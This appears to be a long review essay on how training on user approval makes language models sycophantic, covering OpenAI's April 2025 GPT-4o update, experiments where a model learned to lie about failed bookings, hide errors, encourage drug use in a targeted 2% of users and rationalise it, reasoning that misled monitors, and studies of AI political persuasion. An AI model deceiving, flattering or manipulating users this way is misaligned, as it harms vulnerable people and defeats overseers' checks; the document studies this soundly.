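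Flattery can spread well before it wins. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the standard formula for what ideal reinforcement learning produces when it also penalises drift from the starting model:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta R(x,y)}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose $\beta$ is 10 and the starting model writes the two cafe replies equally often. With the primary reward alone, the trained model flatters 12% of the time. Adding the thumbs reward raises that to 38%, even though the candid reply still scores higher. Adding memory raises it to 52%.

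### Why the checks let it through

OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, for mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes questions about subjects like suicide and health.

OpenAI's release process did not specifically measure sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, already included instructions not to flatter users or agree with them all the time. OpenAI researchers were studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

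The A/B tests favoured the update, but their measures overlapped heavily with what the new reward was raising. A model trained to collect thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them, so the result was weak evidence that anything else had improved. Meta's A/B test had caught the failure of version 12, but the users in OpenAI's test liked what the reward favoured.

By OpenAI's account, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off and worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had found the candidate model too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate users with over-the-top language, and had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never reached the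 formal test results.

OpenAI then had to choose between their impressions and the numbers, and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later said this was "the wrong call".

The test users liked a model that many people mocked a few days later, which is still a little odd. The complaints came from the most vocal users, who may not be typical. A compliment that pleases someone at first may also become irritating after a few days, which would fit OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback.

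### Daily return as a measure of success

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told them that in early 2023 the company contracted an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. This was controversial among colleagues who were used to judging their work by how impressive its demonstrations were. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

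For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. A version known internally as HH did best in A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then selected it partly on how often users came back. The reporting does not show that OpenAI trained directly on return rates, or that anyone asked for a flattering model. No one needed to ask for one, because flattery did well on the measures that decided which model OpenAI chose.

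OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company wants ChatGPT to help users thrive and reach their goals. She said the company watches whether people return because that shows the product is "useful enough to come back to". This is a fair inference for most products, but HH is a counterexample, since people came back to it more often and OpenAI withdrew it as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

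The explicit growth targets in these reports are for the months after the incident. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and wrote that the newer, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The goal in an accompanying memo was 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

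In a later memo, Altman called for "better use of user signals". Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, interprets this as a push for engagement even if it meant more sycophancy. The phrase doesn't necessarily mean that, because companies can also use these signals to find bad answers. But it shows that OpenAI had not abandoned the kind of data that caused trouble in April.

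### A weighting error, or what approval does?

According to OpenAI, this was a correctable mistake. Its engineers examined HH and concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, and the company fixed the problem by restoring the previous model.

The previous model, known as GG and released in March, was also sycophantic. Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The reward added in April cannot explain GG's flattery. A Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima suggests that the flattery came from OpenAI's older practice of showing ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and training GPT-4o updates on their choices.

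Shapira and colleagues work out when training on such choices should increase sycophancy. Under weak optimisation, the result depends on the replies a starting model writes to people who hold a false belief. If the replies that agree with the belief get a higher average reward than those that correct it, training will produce more agreement.

To see how often this happens, they took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n selection, which picks the highest-scoring of several replies, increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

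They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, since someone with a misconception will tend to prefer a reply that confirms it. They have not tested this. If they are right, ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are close to the worst case, because the rater is always the person who asked.

The best evidence against a general taste for flattery comes from a Meta paper, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers graded answers in three public collections of human preferences. The share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they chose the less agreeable one by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. They conclude that a general preference for agreement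 among raters is too broad an explanation for why models learn to flatter.

Their breakdown is less reassuring. In Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on answers, the gap reached 23.4 points when the user was wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter. In Community Alignment, where annotators from five countries rated answers for a study of diverse values, it was −2.3 points. A preference that is weak overall can still be strong in conversations about quarrels and grievances. OpenAI admitted that deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus.

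A Stanford experiment with 2,405 people, published in *Science* in March 2026, supports the same conclusion. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) reports that one conversation with a flattering AI left people more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that AI more and wanted to use it again. A test that rewards systems for bringing users back would therefore favour a flattering AI.

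The sudden increase in sycophancy in April looks like the result of a weighting error, but ChatGPT already tended to agree with users before then. That tendency looks like a predictable result of training on approval, and developers have to keep counteracting it.

### What OpenAI changed, and what persisted

OpenAI promised to treat personality and other behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

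OpenAI also changed the reward by scoring responses for sycophancy and using the score as a training signal, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed test where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the slower reasoning version 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies from the standard model were 69% rarer among free users and 75% rarer among paying ones. If the same grader supplied both the reward and the results, some of this gain may be specific to that grader. Still, the results are good evidence that a developer can counter the tendency of user approval to make a model sycophantic.

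When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was cold, and OpenAI quickly restored the old one for paying subscribers. It also made GPT-5 warmer, adding phrases like "Good question". In a notice quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, OpenAI said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, when about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Silberling (2026) reports in *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy. Officials had said internally that they struggled to contain its potential for harm. One man told the Journal that the model had talked him out of suicide, while other users and bereaved families had sued. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT,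 of whom nine went to hospital and three died. It is unclear from these cases how much of the harm came from flattery, and HH was available for only a few days.

Other companies' models are sycophantic too. The Stanford study tested 11 models from several companies, and on average they endorsed users' behaviour 49 percentage points more often than people did. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports a study by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models quickly dropped established climate facts when users pushed back. Another Stanford team retested known weaknesses of language models and found that nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after they were first described. Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that sycophancy was one of three that had grown.

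Replacing human raters with an AI judge may not solve the problem. Shapira and colleagues see their results as supporting feedback from explicit rules or other models. But when Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with AI judges, grading rules that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy led to about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rules that played those values down. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had picked values likely to have this effect. When they chose values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

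Memory may contribute more to sycophancy. In May 2025 OpenAI said it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points. Earlier conversation that revealed a personality had a similar effect, even when the personality was someone else's, while long neutral text slightly reduced agreement. A developer that tests for sycophancy only in new chats, with no profile or history, would therefore tend to underestimate how much of it regular users see.

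## Experiments that train a model on the approval of simulated users

OpenAI did not publish the rewards behind its April 2025 update, so outsiders can't tell how much of ChatGPT's flattery came from the thumbs-up signal. Some months earlier, Williams and colleagues had studied that kind of signal in isolation. They further trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, to win users' approval. Other language models played the users, because repeatedly retraining a chatbot on real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful.

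### The training loop

Each conversation starts from a short description of a person and what they want. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 of these descriptions, and no training run used the same one twice. The Llama model replies, and in two of the four settings the simulated user then answers and gets a second reply.

A rating model scores each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. It assigns a probability $p(k)$ to each possible rating $k$, and the reward is the average:

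$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,p(k)$$

If it gives a 60% chance to an 8 and a 40% chance to a 5, the reward is 6.8.

Real users press a feedback button only occasionally. To imitate this, the researchers gave a thumbs-up to the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and a thumbs-down to the worst-rated sixteenth, and ignored the rest. They then trained the model on both groups using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method that can learn from a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down, whereas Meta's preference model needs two answers to the same question. The updated model held a new batch of conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

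### What the model learned in four settings

In *therapy talk*, simulated users describe a temptation such as gambling, drinking or theft, and the researchers told the rating model that these users want the chatbot's approval. The trained chatbot gave it enthusiastically, telling a chef who had survived an overdose that a small hit of heroin before a critic's visit was a great idea.

In *booking help*, the chatbot tries to reserve a flight, hotel, table or ticket with a tool that always returns an error. Users can't see the error, and they dislike hearing about it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it questioned whether the user really wanted to go, or kept asking for details without mentioning the error.

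Simulated users who ask for *advice on a risky act* are undecided, and another model estimates how likely they are to go ahead after reading the chatbot's reply. Those who go ahead report that it felt wonderful, which tends to raise their next rating. The chatbot can therefore score higher by getting users to act, and it learned to leave out the risks. When a simulated transplant patient wondered about skipping a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection, the chatbot suggested taking a little break.

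The *political questions* come from simulated liberals, conservatives, socialists and members of the alt-right. The model learned to infer their views from the wording and to agree, even when a user favoured political violence.

| Setting | Average rating before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking help | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Advice on a risky act | 8.35 | 9.50 |
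| Political questions | 6.76 | 9.62 |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and some of it carried over to new settings. The model trained on risky advice lied consistently about bookings without having been trained on them, and earned an average rating of 7.68 there. Other habits did not transfer. The model trained on bookings got slightly lower ratings in therapy conversations than the original model.

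### Finding the 2%

In these runs every user rewarded the harmful reply, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. Many people who ask for help with their drinking would rate honest advice more highly than encouragement to drink. The researchers therefore made most of the therapy users independent people who wanted the chatbot to discourage them, and the rest "gameable", their word for users whose approval a chatbot can win by harmful means. The chatbot also received notes on each user, as it would in a product with a memory, and these included character traits.

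Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating everyone else normally. Williams and colleagues illustrate this with two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife and wants to stop. Both send the same message, but the notes describe one as willing to explore the causes of his anger and the other as believing the chatbot infallible. The model offers to help the first explore those causes and tells the second to yell more often.

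The ratings explain why the model learned to tell users apart.

| Therapy model | Rating from gameable users | Rating from independent users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained with only gameable users | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 |

A model that encouraged everyone would get an average rating of only about 1.6 in a population where 98% of users are independent. The model trained on the mixed population averages 7.13, compared with 6.74 for the original. Only 0.04 of that 0.39-point gain comes from the gameable users, and the rest comes from pleasing the majority slightly more. An operator watching the average would see a modest, mostly genuine improvement.

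The model could still learn from such a small gain because training adjusts it conversation by conversation. In a post about the study, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of exploitable conversations matters more than their share. A language model, for example, can talk about Paris even if far less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. A service that collected ten million ratings would get 200,000 of them from a 2% minority, which is more than all the openings in this study.

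The notes made gameable users easy to recognise, so the researchers tried other cues, with half the users gameable. In one version, the only cue was that gameable users liked red and independent users liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than it had with users described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with independent users.

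### How this happens without a plan

In a talk, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll describes the experiment's objective, getting a thumbs-up from users, as fairly reasonable.

The model's replies vary at random, so one reply to a smoker might leave out a warning that another includes. If a gameable user rates the reply without the warning slightly higher, it may end up among the thumbs-up examples, and the next version of the model will leave out such warnings a little more often with users like that. The new version's replies also vary, and the ones that go a bit further are rewarded in turn. An independent user gives the same reply a low rating, so training also makes the model less likely to produce it when the notes describe someone independent. After several rounds, the model treats the two kinds of user differently, depending on what the notes say about them. The red and blue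 experiment shows that this can happen without the model having a goal or any understanding of manipulation.

In security research, a backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a certain cue. Researchers usually worry about an attacker planting one, but here ordinary feedback created one. Williams and colleagues point out that personalisation and a backdoor can look the same from outside, since in both cases the model treats one kind of user differently. They add that users could train a backdoor into a model through their ratings, deliberately or by accident.

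### Two remedies that only partly worked

The researchers first mixed ordinary safety training into every round, using two public collections of human judgements about harmful and harmless replies. This reduced harm slightly in some settings. It made little difference in therapy conversations, even when safety examples were as much as 75% of the training data.

They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of this judge, including one with a long list of ethical principles and one that rated harm from 1 to 5. Another version used the rejected replies as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best, and the benefits of the better ones did not add up when they were combined.

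Filtering failed in two ways. In booking help, it stopped the model from inventing reservations, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead. One user wanted two tickets to *Swan Lake* for herself and her mother, and had mentioned that ballet might be slow. When the ticket system failed, the filtered model didn't mention the error. It agreed that the pace "might not be for everyone" and asked what else they might enjoy. The judge missed this behaviour even though the researchers had shown it the error and told it that hiding errors counted as deception. The user is arguably worse off than if the model had invented a reservation, because she would eventually discover that the reservation was false but probably won't discover that the model hid an error.

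In therapy talk, the model learned harmful behaviour even though the judge flagged it. By the end of training, the judge was rejecting almost every conversation. Williams and colleagues think the model extrapolated from the mild examples that remained. Suppose a judge removes everything above 2 on a five-point scale of harm. If users still rate replies at level 2 above replies at level 1, each round of training pushes the model towards more harm, and no example trains it to stop at 2. Besides removing unacceptable replies, a developer would therefore have to check whether the ratings favour the more harmful of the acceptable ones, which is much harder.

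The judge could still be useful as a final check on replies before users see them. It would have caught most of the harmful therapy and political replies, but missed many of the subtler ones in the other two settings.

### Why standard tests missed most of it

Williams and colleagues ran the trained models through three public tests. The first measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user hints at an answer. The second measures how much its feedback on an argument, poem or solution depends on whether the user likes the work or wrote it. The third measures how likely the model is to produce at least one toxic completion in 25 attempts to finish a sentence. Lower scores are better on all three.

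| Training | Quiz sycophancy | Feedback sycophancy | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk plus safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking help | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on a risky act | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

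The test results did worsen when the behaviour was blatant, with toxicity and quiz sycophancy both rising by half in the model that encouraged harmful behaviour in every therapy user. But the model that lied about bookings scored exactly the same as the original, and the one that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better. The therapy model with added safety data still encouraged people to harm themselves, yet it had the best scores in the table for quiz sycophancy and toxicity, and the second best for feedback sycophancy. A company that relied on these tests would probably have picked it as the safest.

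The test questions contain no sign that a gameable user is asking, so they don't trigger the targeted behaviour. In the comments under their post, the researchers guessed that adding the gameable traits to the test questions would produce much worse scores. This check would be easy to run on any product with a memory, but a tester has to know which traits to add. A tester could also read samples of the training conversations, but normally only the developer can do this.

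### Reasons that fit the reward

The researchers also gave a trained model a private scratchpad, which they had not used during training, and asked it to explain its goals before replying. The model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. When a man trying to stay off methamphetamine asked about using it to get through the week, the model wrote that approving would help him feel "worthy and hopeful". The model planned a reply about the dangers of relapse when the same request came with notes that gave the user the traits of an independent person.

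They then tried to rule out any such excuse by writing in the notes that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully if he took the drug. The model still recommended it in 19 of 20 attempts, in one case reasoning that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". The remaining attempt was the only time in the analysis that reasoning led it away from the harmful advice. In a few other cases it wrote openly about exploiting the user's weaknesses.

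Williams and colleagues call this *motivated reasoning*, a psychology term for arguing towards a conclusion one already favours. These transcripts were selected, so they don't show how often it happens. The instructions also pressed the model to keep asking why it had each goal until it reached the "root" of its motivation, which could lead a small model to make one up. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produced the answer, so the scratchpads are weak evidence of an intention to manipulate. They are better evidence that asking a model to think first won't reliably undo what it has learned from a reward.

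Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found the same pattern outside conversations with users. They trained the same Llama model on tasks such as complying with harmful requests or choosing a delayed payoff, then gave it written principles requiring the opposite. As training went on, the model followed the principles less and increasingly reinterpreted them to suit what it was doing. A small monitoring model sometimes spotted a violation correctly from the answer alone but changed its verdict after reading the reasoning, and did so more often as training continued. The reasoning misled a more capable monitor in at most 2 of 60 cases. The experiment did not involve different kinds of users, so it supports the finding about reasoning but not the one about targeting.

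### How far the result reaches

The obvious weakness is the simulated users. The researchers instructed the rating model to reward approval of overspending, so the high ratings for it are unsurprising. They also made the booking tool fail every time and made risky acts turn out well. The experiment therefore shows what happens when some feedback rewards harm, but not how often real feedback does so. The safety-trained model changed within a few rounds, picked out 2% of users and found a way around a filter, none of which was obvious beforehand.

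Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how common it is. Their argument requires only a small minority of real users to give exploitable feedback, and they give several reasons to expect this: people like validation, they rate a reply before its consequences appear, they can't see everything a chatbot has done, and a few may deliberately reward bad behaviour. They also cite a concurrent study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, which found similar effects in lower-stakes tasks when real people judged the answers.

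Some evidence suggests that actual users differ in roughly this way. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy. About 9.5% expressed serious concerns, such as the chatbot validating harmful thoughts, while other users welcomed its support. But people who post about sycophancy are not a random sample, and liking support is very different from rewarding a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so we can't tell from this study whether the share of gameable users is 2%, more or far less.

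*Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for well-being, cites reports of a similar danger in real conversations, where chatbots kept affirming the delusions of frightened or uncertain users instead of suggesting ordinary explanations. Williams and colleagues noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on apps from companies known to train on user feedback, including Chai. These cases fit their results, but there are only a handful of them, and companion apps may also attract more people already in distress.

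The researchers repeated the training on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour rose significantly in those too, which makes model size less of a concern for the study. But all of these are small models from 2024. A stronger model might recognise vulnerable users from subtler clues, or it might retain more of its safety training, and these runs can't show which effect would be larger. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm than training on one or two turns, although the researchers had expected longer conversations to make manipulation worse.

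A commercial system would also combine user approval with other rewards, as OpenAI did. That could restrain the behaviour, but adding safety data failed to do so, which suggests that other rewards won't always be enough. A reward can also cause problems without favouring anything as extreme as drug use. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training models merely to sound warmer also made them more sycophantic.

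Training can instead reduce deception when the reward measures what the listener ends up believing. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, simulated conversations such as a seller describing a house to a buyer. After each message, a language model estimated the buyer's beliefs about the house, which the researchers compared with the facts. Models given the usual training on human feedback still deceived at an average rate of 43%. When the researchers trained a model with a reward against deception, it deceived 77.6% less than other models trained to follow instructions. That reward depends on a list of true facts to check against, which exists for a house but not for a question such as whether Mateo should see his anger as a strength.

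## Training a model to change political opinions

Abdulhai and colleagues rewarded a model for leaving a simulated buyer with true beliefs about a house. Researchers can also reward a model for any movement towards a chosen opinion, right or wrong. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried this on real people. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* reports their three experiments, which involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues.

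Each participant first rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. One example was that Britain should build housing on low-quality green-belt land, such as scrubland. They then chatted with a model instructed to persuade them without revealing this aim, and rated the statement again. If the control group, which had no persuasive conversation, averaged 50 afterwards and the others averaged 58, the effect would be 8 percentage points. Participants needed only two exchanges to be paid, but they averaged seven, over about nine minutes.

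GPT-4o shifted people's political opinions 41% further by chatting with them than by showing them a single 200-word message. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of its conversations remained.

### Opinion change as the reward

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 persuasive conversations to make a reward model that predicts, from the conversation up to a given reply, how far the participant's opinion will move. The system used best-of-n selection, as Chai had, with at least 12 candidate replies at each turn (20 in the last experiment). An app's logs don't record opinions, so an operator that wanted to use this reward would have to ask users for their opinions or guess them.

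The reward model raised the persuasiveness of two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, by an average of 2.32 points. The smaller model went from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive model. A group with little money could therefore build a highly persuasive model and avoid the safeguards on commercial ones. Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, a gain that could be due to chance.

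Commercial frontier models gained much less, 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to select from. Their method also compared only replies written under the same persuasion strategy, so a system free to switch strategies might gain more.

The table compares the reward with the other changes they tried. The starting effect is what a conversation achieved without the change.

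| Change | Points gained | Starting effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | 8.6 |
| Reward model, open models | +2.32 | 7.3 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | +2.29 | 8.3 |
| Ten times more computing power in pretraining (projected) | +1.59 | 10.6 |
| Reward model, frontier models | +0.63 | 9.8 |
| Personal information about the participant | +0.43 | 8.5 |

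The biggest gain came from OpenAI's own post-training, since the two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size. Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't see what OpenAI had changed. Judging by its date, the newer version is probably the one OpenAI went back to after withdrawing the April update that flattered users.

Personalisation added 0.43 points, which is surprisingly little given how much people worry about political messages built on personal data. No version gained more than a point, even the fullest, in which the model received the participant's age, education, party, ideology and own explanation of their view. But every model in the experiment could already adapt to what the person said, so the 0.43 points measure what personal data adds to a conversation in which people are already explaining their objections.

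### More claims, more of them wrong

The most persuasive models filled their replies with checkable claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation when instructed to use facts and evidence, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight strategies in the experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Models were less persuasive when told to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to draw out the participant's views before arguing (deep canvassing), than when simply told to be persuasive.

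Extra claims explain only part of the reward model's effect. In the open models, it added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The reward model probably also favoured other qualities, such as whether a claim answered the participant's last message.

The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points in the open models. Other changes lowered accuracy more. For example, the instruction to use facts cut the newer GPT-4o's accuracy from 78% to 62%.

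Hackenburg and colleagues then picked the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the model, strategy, training and personal information. These conversations shifted people's opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in an average condition, and 29.7% of the claims in them were inaccurate, compared with 16.0%. In the version published in *Science*, they revised the 29.7% to 30.0% and reported 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6. A participant in one of these conversations would therefore have read nearly seven inaccurate claims, rather than the average of about one.

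The researchers think the falsehoods are a by-product of persuasion, not its cause. When they told the larger Llama model to make up evidence whenever this would persuade better, inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points but persuasion did not increase. They also compared all the conditions while holding the total number of claims constant, and found no sign that more inaccurate claims meant more persuasion. On this view, models persuade through the number of claims they make, and a model that makes more claims gets more wrong.

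The first reason is weak, because the instruction to lie hardly changed how often the model made false claims. The second is better, though it is still a correlation. Even if they are right, a reward for persuasion does not penalise a false claim that persuades as well as a true one.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, which suggests that false claims persuade about as well as true ones. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

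### Good reasons, or too many to check

Changing your mind because you learned something relevant is normally good. The best evidence that AI can persuade in this way comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to explain it and give their evidence. GPT-4 Turbo then answered each person's points in a three-round conversation that took about eight minutes. Belief fell by about 20%, with no significant rebound two months later.

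*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why this works by removing possible causes one at a time. The AI still reduced belief when participants knew it was meant to change their minds, when it was instructed only to inform them, and when its replies were half as long. Even a single tailored message reduced belief. The effect weakened substantially only when the AI was instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoning. These results are evidence against the idea that AI persuades people by wearing them down.

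The strongest evidence that volume matters comes from a contest between an AI and elite debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues paid 56 debaters, including four world champions, to research political issues and argue in text chats. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

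Nobody can check 37 claims during a chat of about 14 minutes, but people might still be responding sensibly to them. Each claim may add a little to the case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People may also just take a long list as a sign of a strong case, which would be a much worse reason to change their minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations using their data.

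The two sets of results may be compatible. Most conspiracy theories are false, so a few strong facts can greatly weaken them, and a reply half as long can still include those facts. Few such facts exist on tax rates or green-belt housing, where the number of arguments may matter more.

The same method also works in reverse, which is a more serious challenge to the hopeful view. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4o argue for or against it.

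| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after arguing for | Belief after arguing against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary version | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary version, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The first two rows show no clear advantage for the truth. With either version, participants also rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as stronger and more informative than those against it. A company that relied on users' ratings would therefore not detect the misleading replies, and might even reward them.

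The last row is more encouraging, because one instruction removed about two-thirds of the misleading effect and left the debunking roughly intact. A developer can therefore give the truth an advantage. The remaining 4.6 points suggest that a model can also mislead by selecting true facts, although about 6% of its claims were still false. When a second conversation corrected the false claims from the first two versions, belief fell below its starting level. The newer GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories, whereas the ordinary GPT-4o had nearly always complied.

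*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which AI was less successful at arguing for a falsehood when the listener was already confident of the truth. When the listener had little confidence, the AI was equally persuasive whether it argued for the truth or a falsehood. People probably turn to chatbots most often about things they are unsure of.

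### From opinions to votes and signatures

*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a trial published in *Nature* with more than 2,000 participants. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris after about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured her.

Different things seem to influence people's actions and their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. The share who signed rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The models and strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies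 for getting signatures, raising the share who signed by 16.2 points. Helping people plan how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

A campaign that trained a reward model on petition signatures might end up with a rather different chatbot from the fact-heavy one that a reward for opinion change favours. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't train such a reward model. The petition conversations also worked mostly on people who already supported the cause, so they may have mobilised more people than they converted.

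### Would people have these conversations?

All these studies recruited participants to talk to a persuasive partner. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that, outside a study, few people may choose to sustain a demanding political discussion with an AI. In October 2026, NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* reported that some Americans do ask AI to research their ballot or even to choose a candidate. They appear to be a small minority of users. According to Anthropic, about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 were about elections and voting, and about 0.01% were requests for a voting recommendation.

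Campaigns can also start the conversation. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that US campaigns are experimenting with AI text messages to hear from voters and sometimes persuade them. But people can ignore a text more easily than a paid survey.

The best test so far of persuasion in everyday use is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). They built a general-purpose assistant, which 3,160 people used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant for those eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

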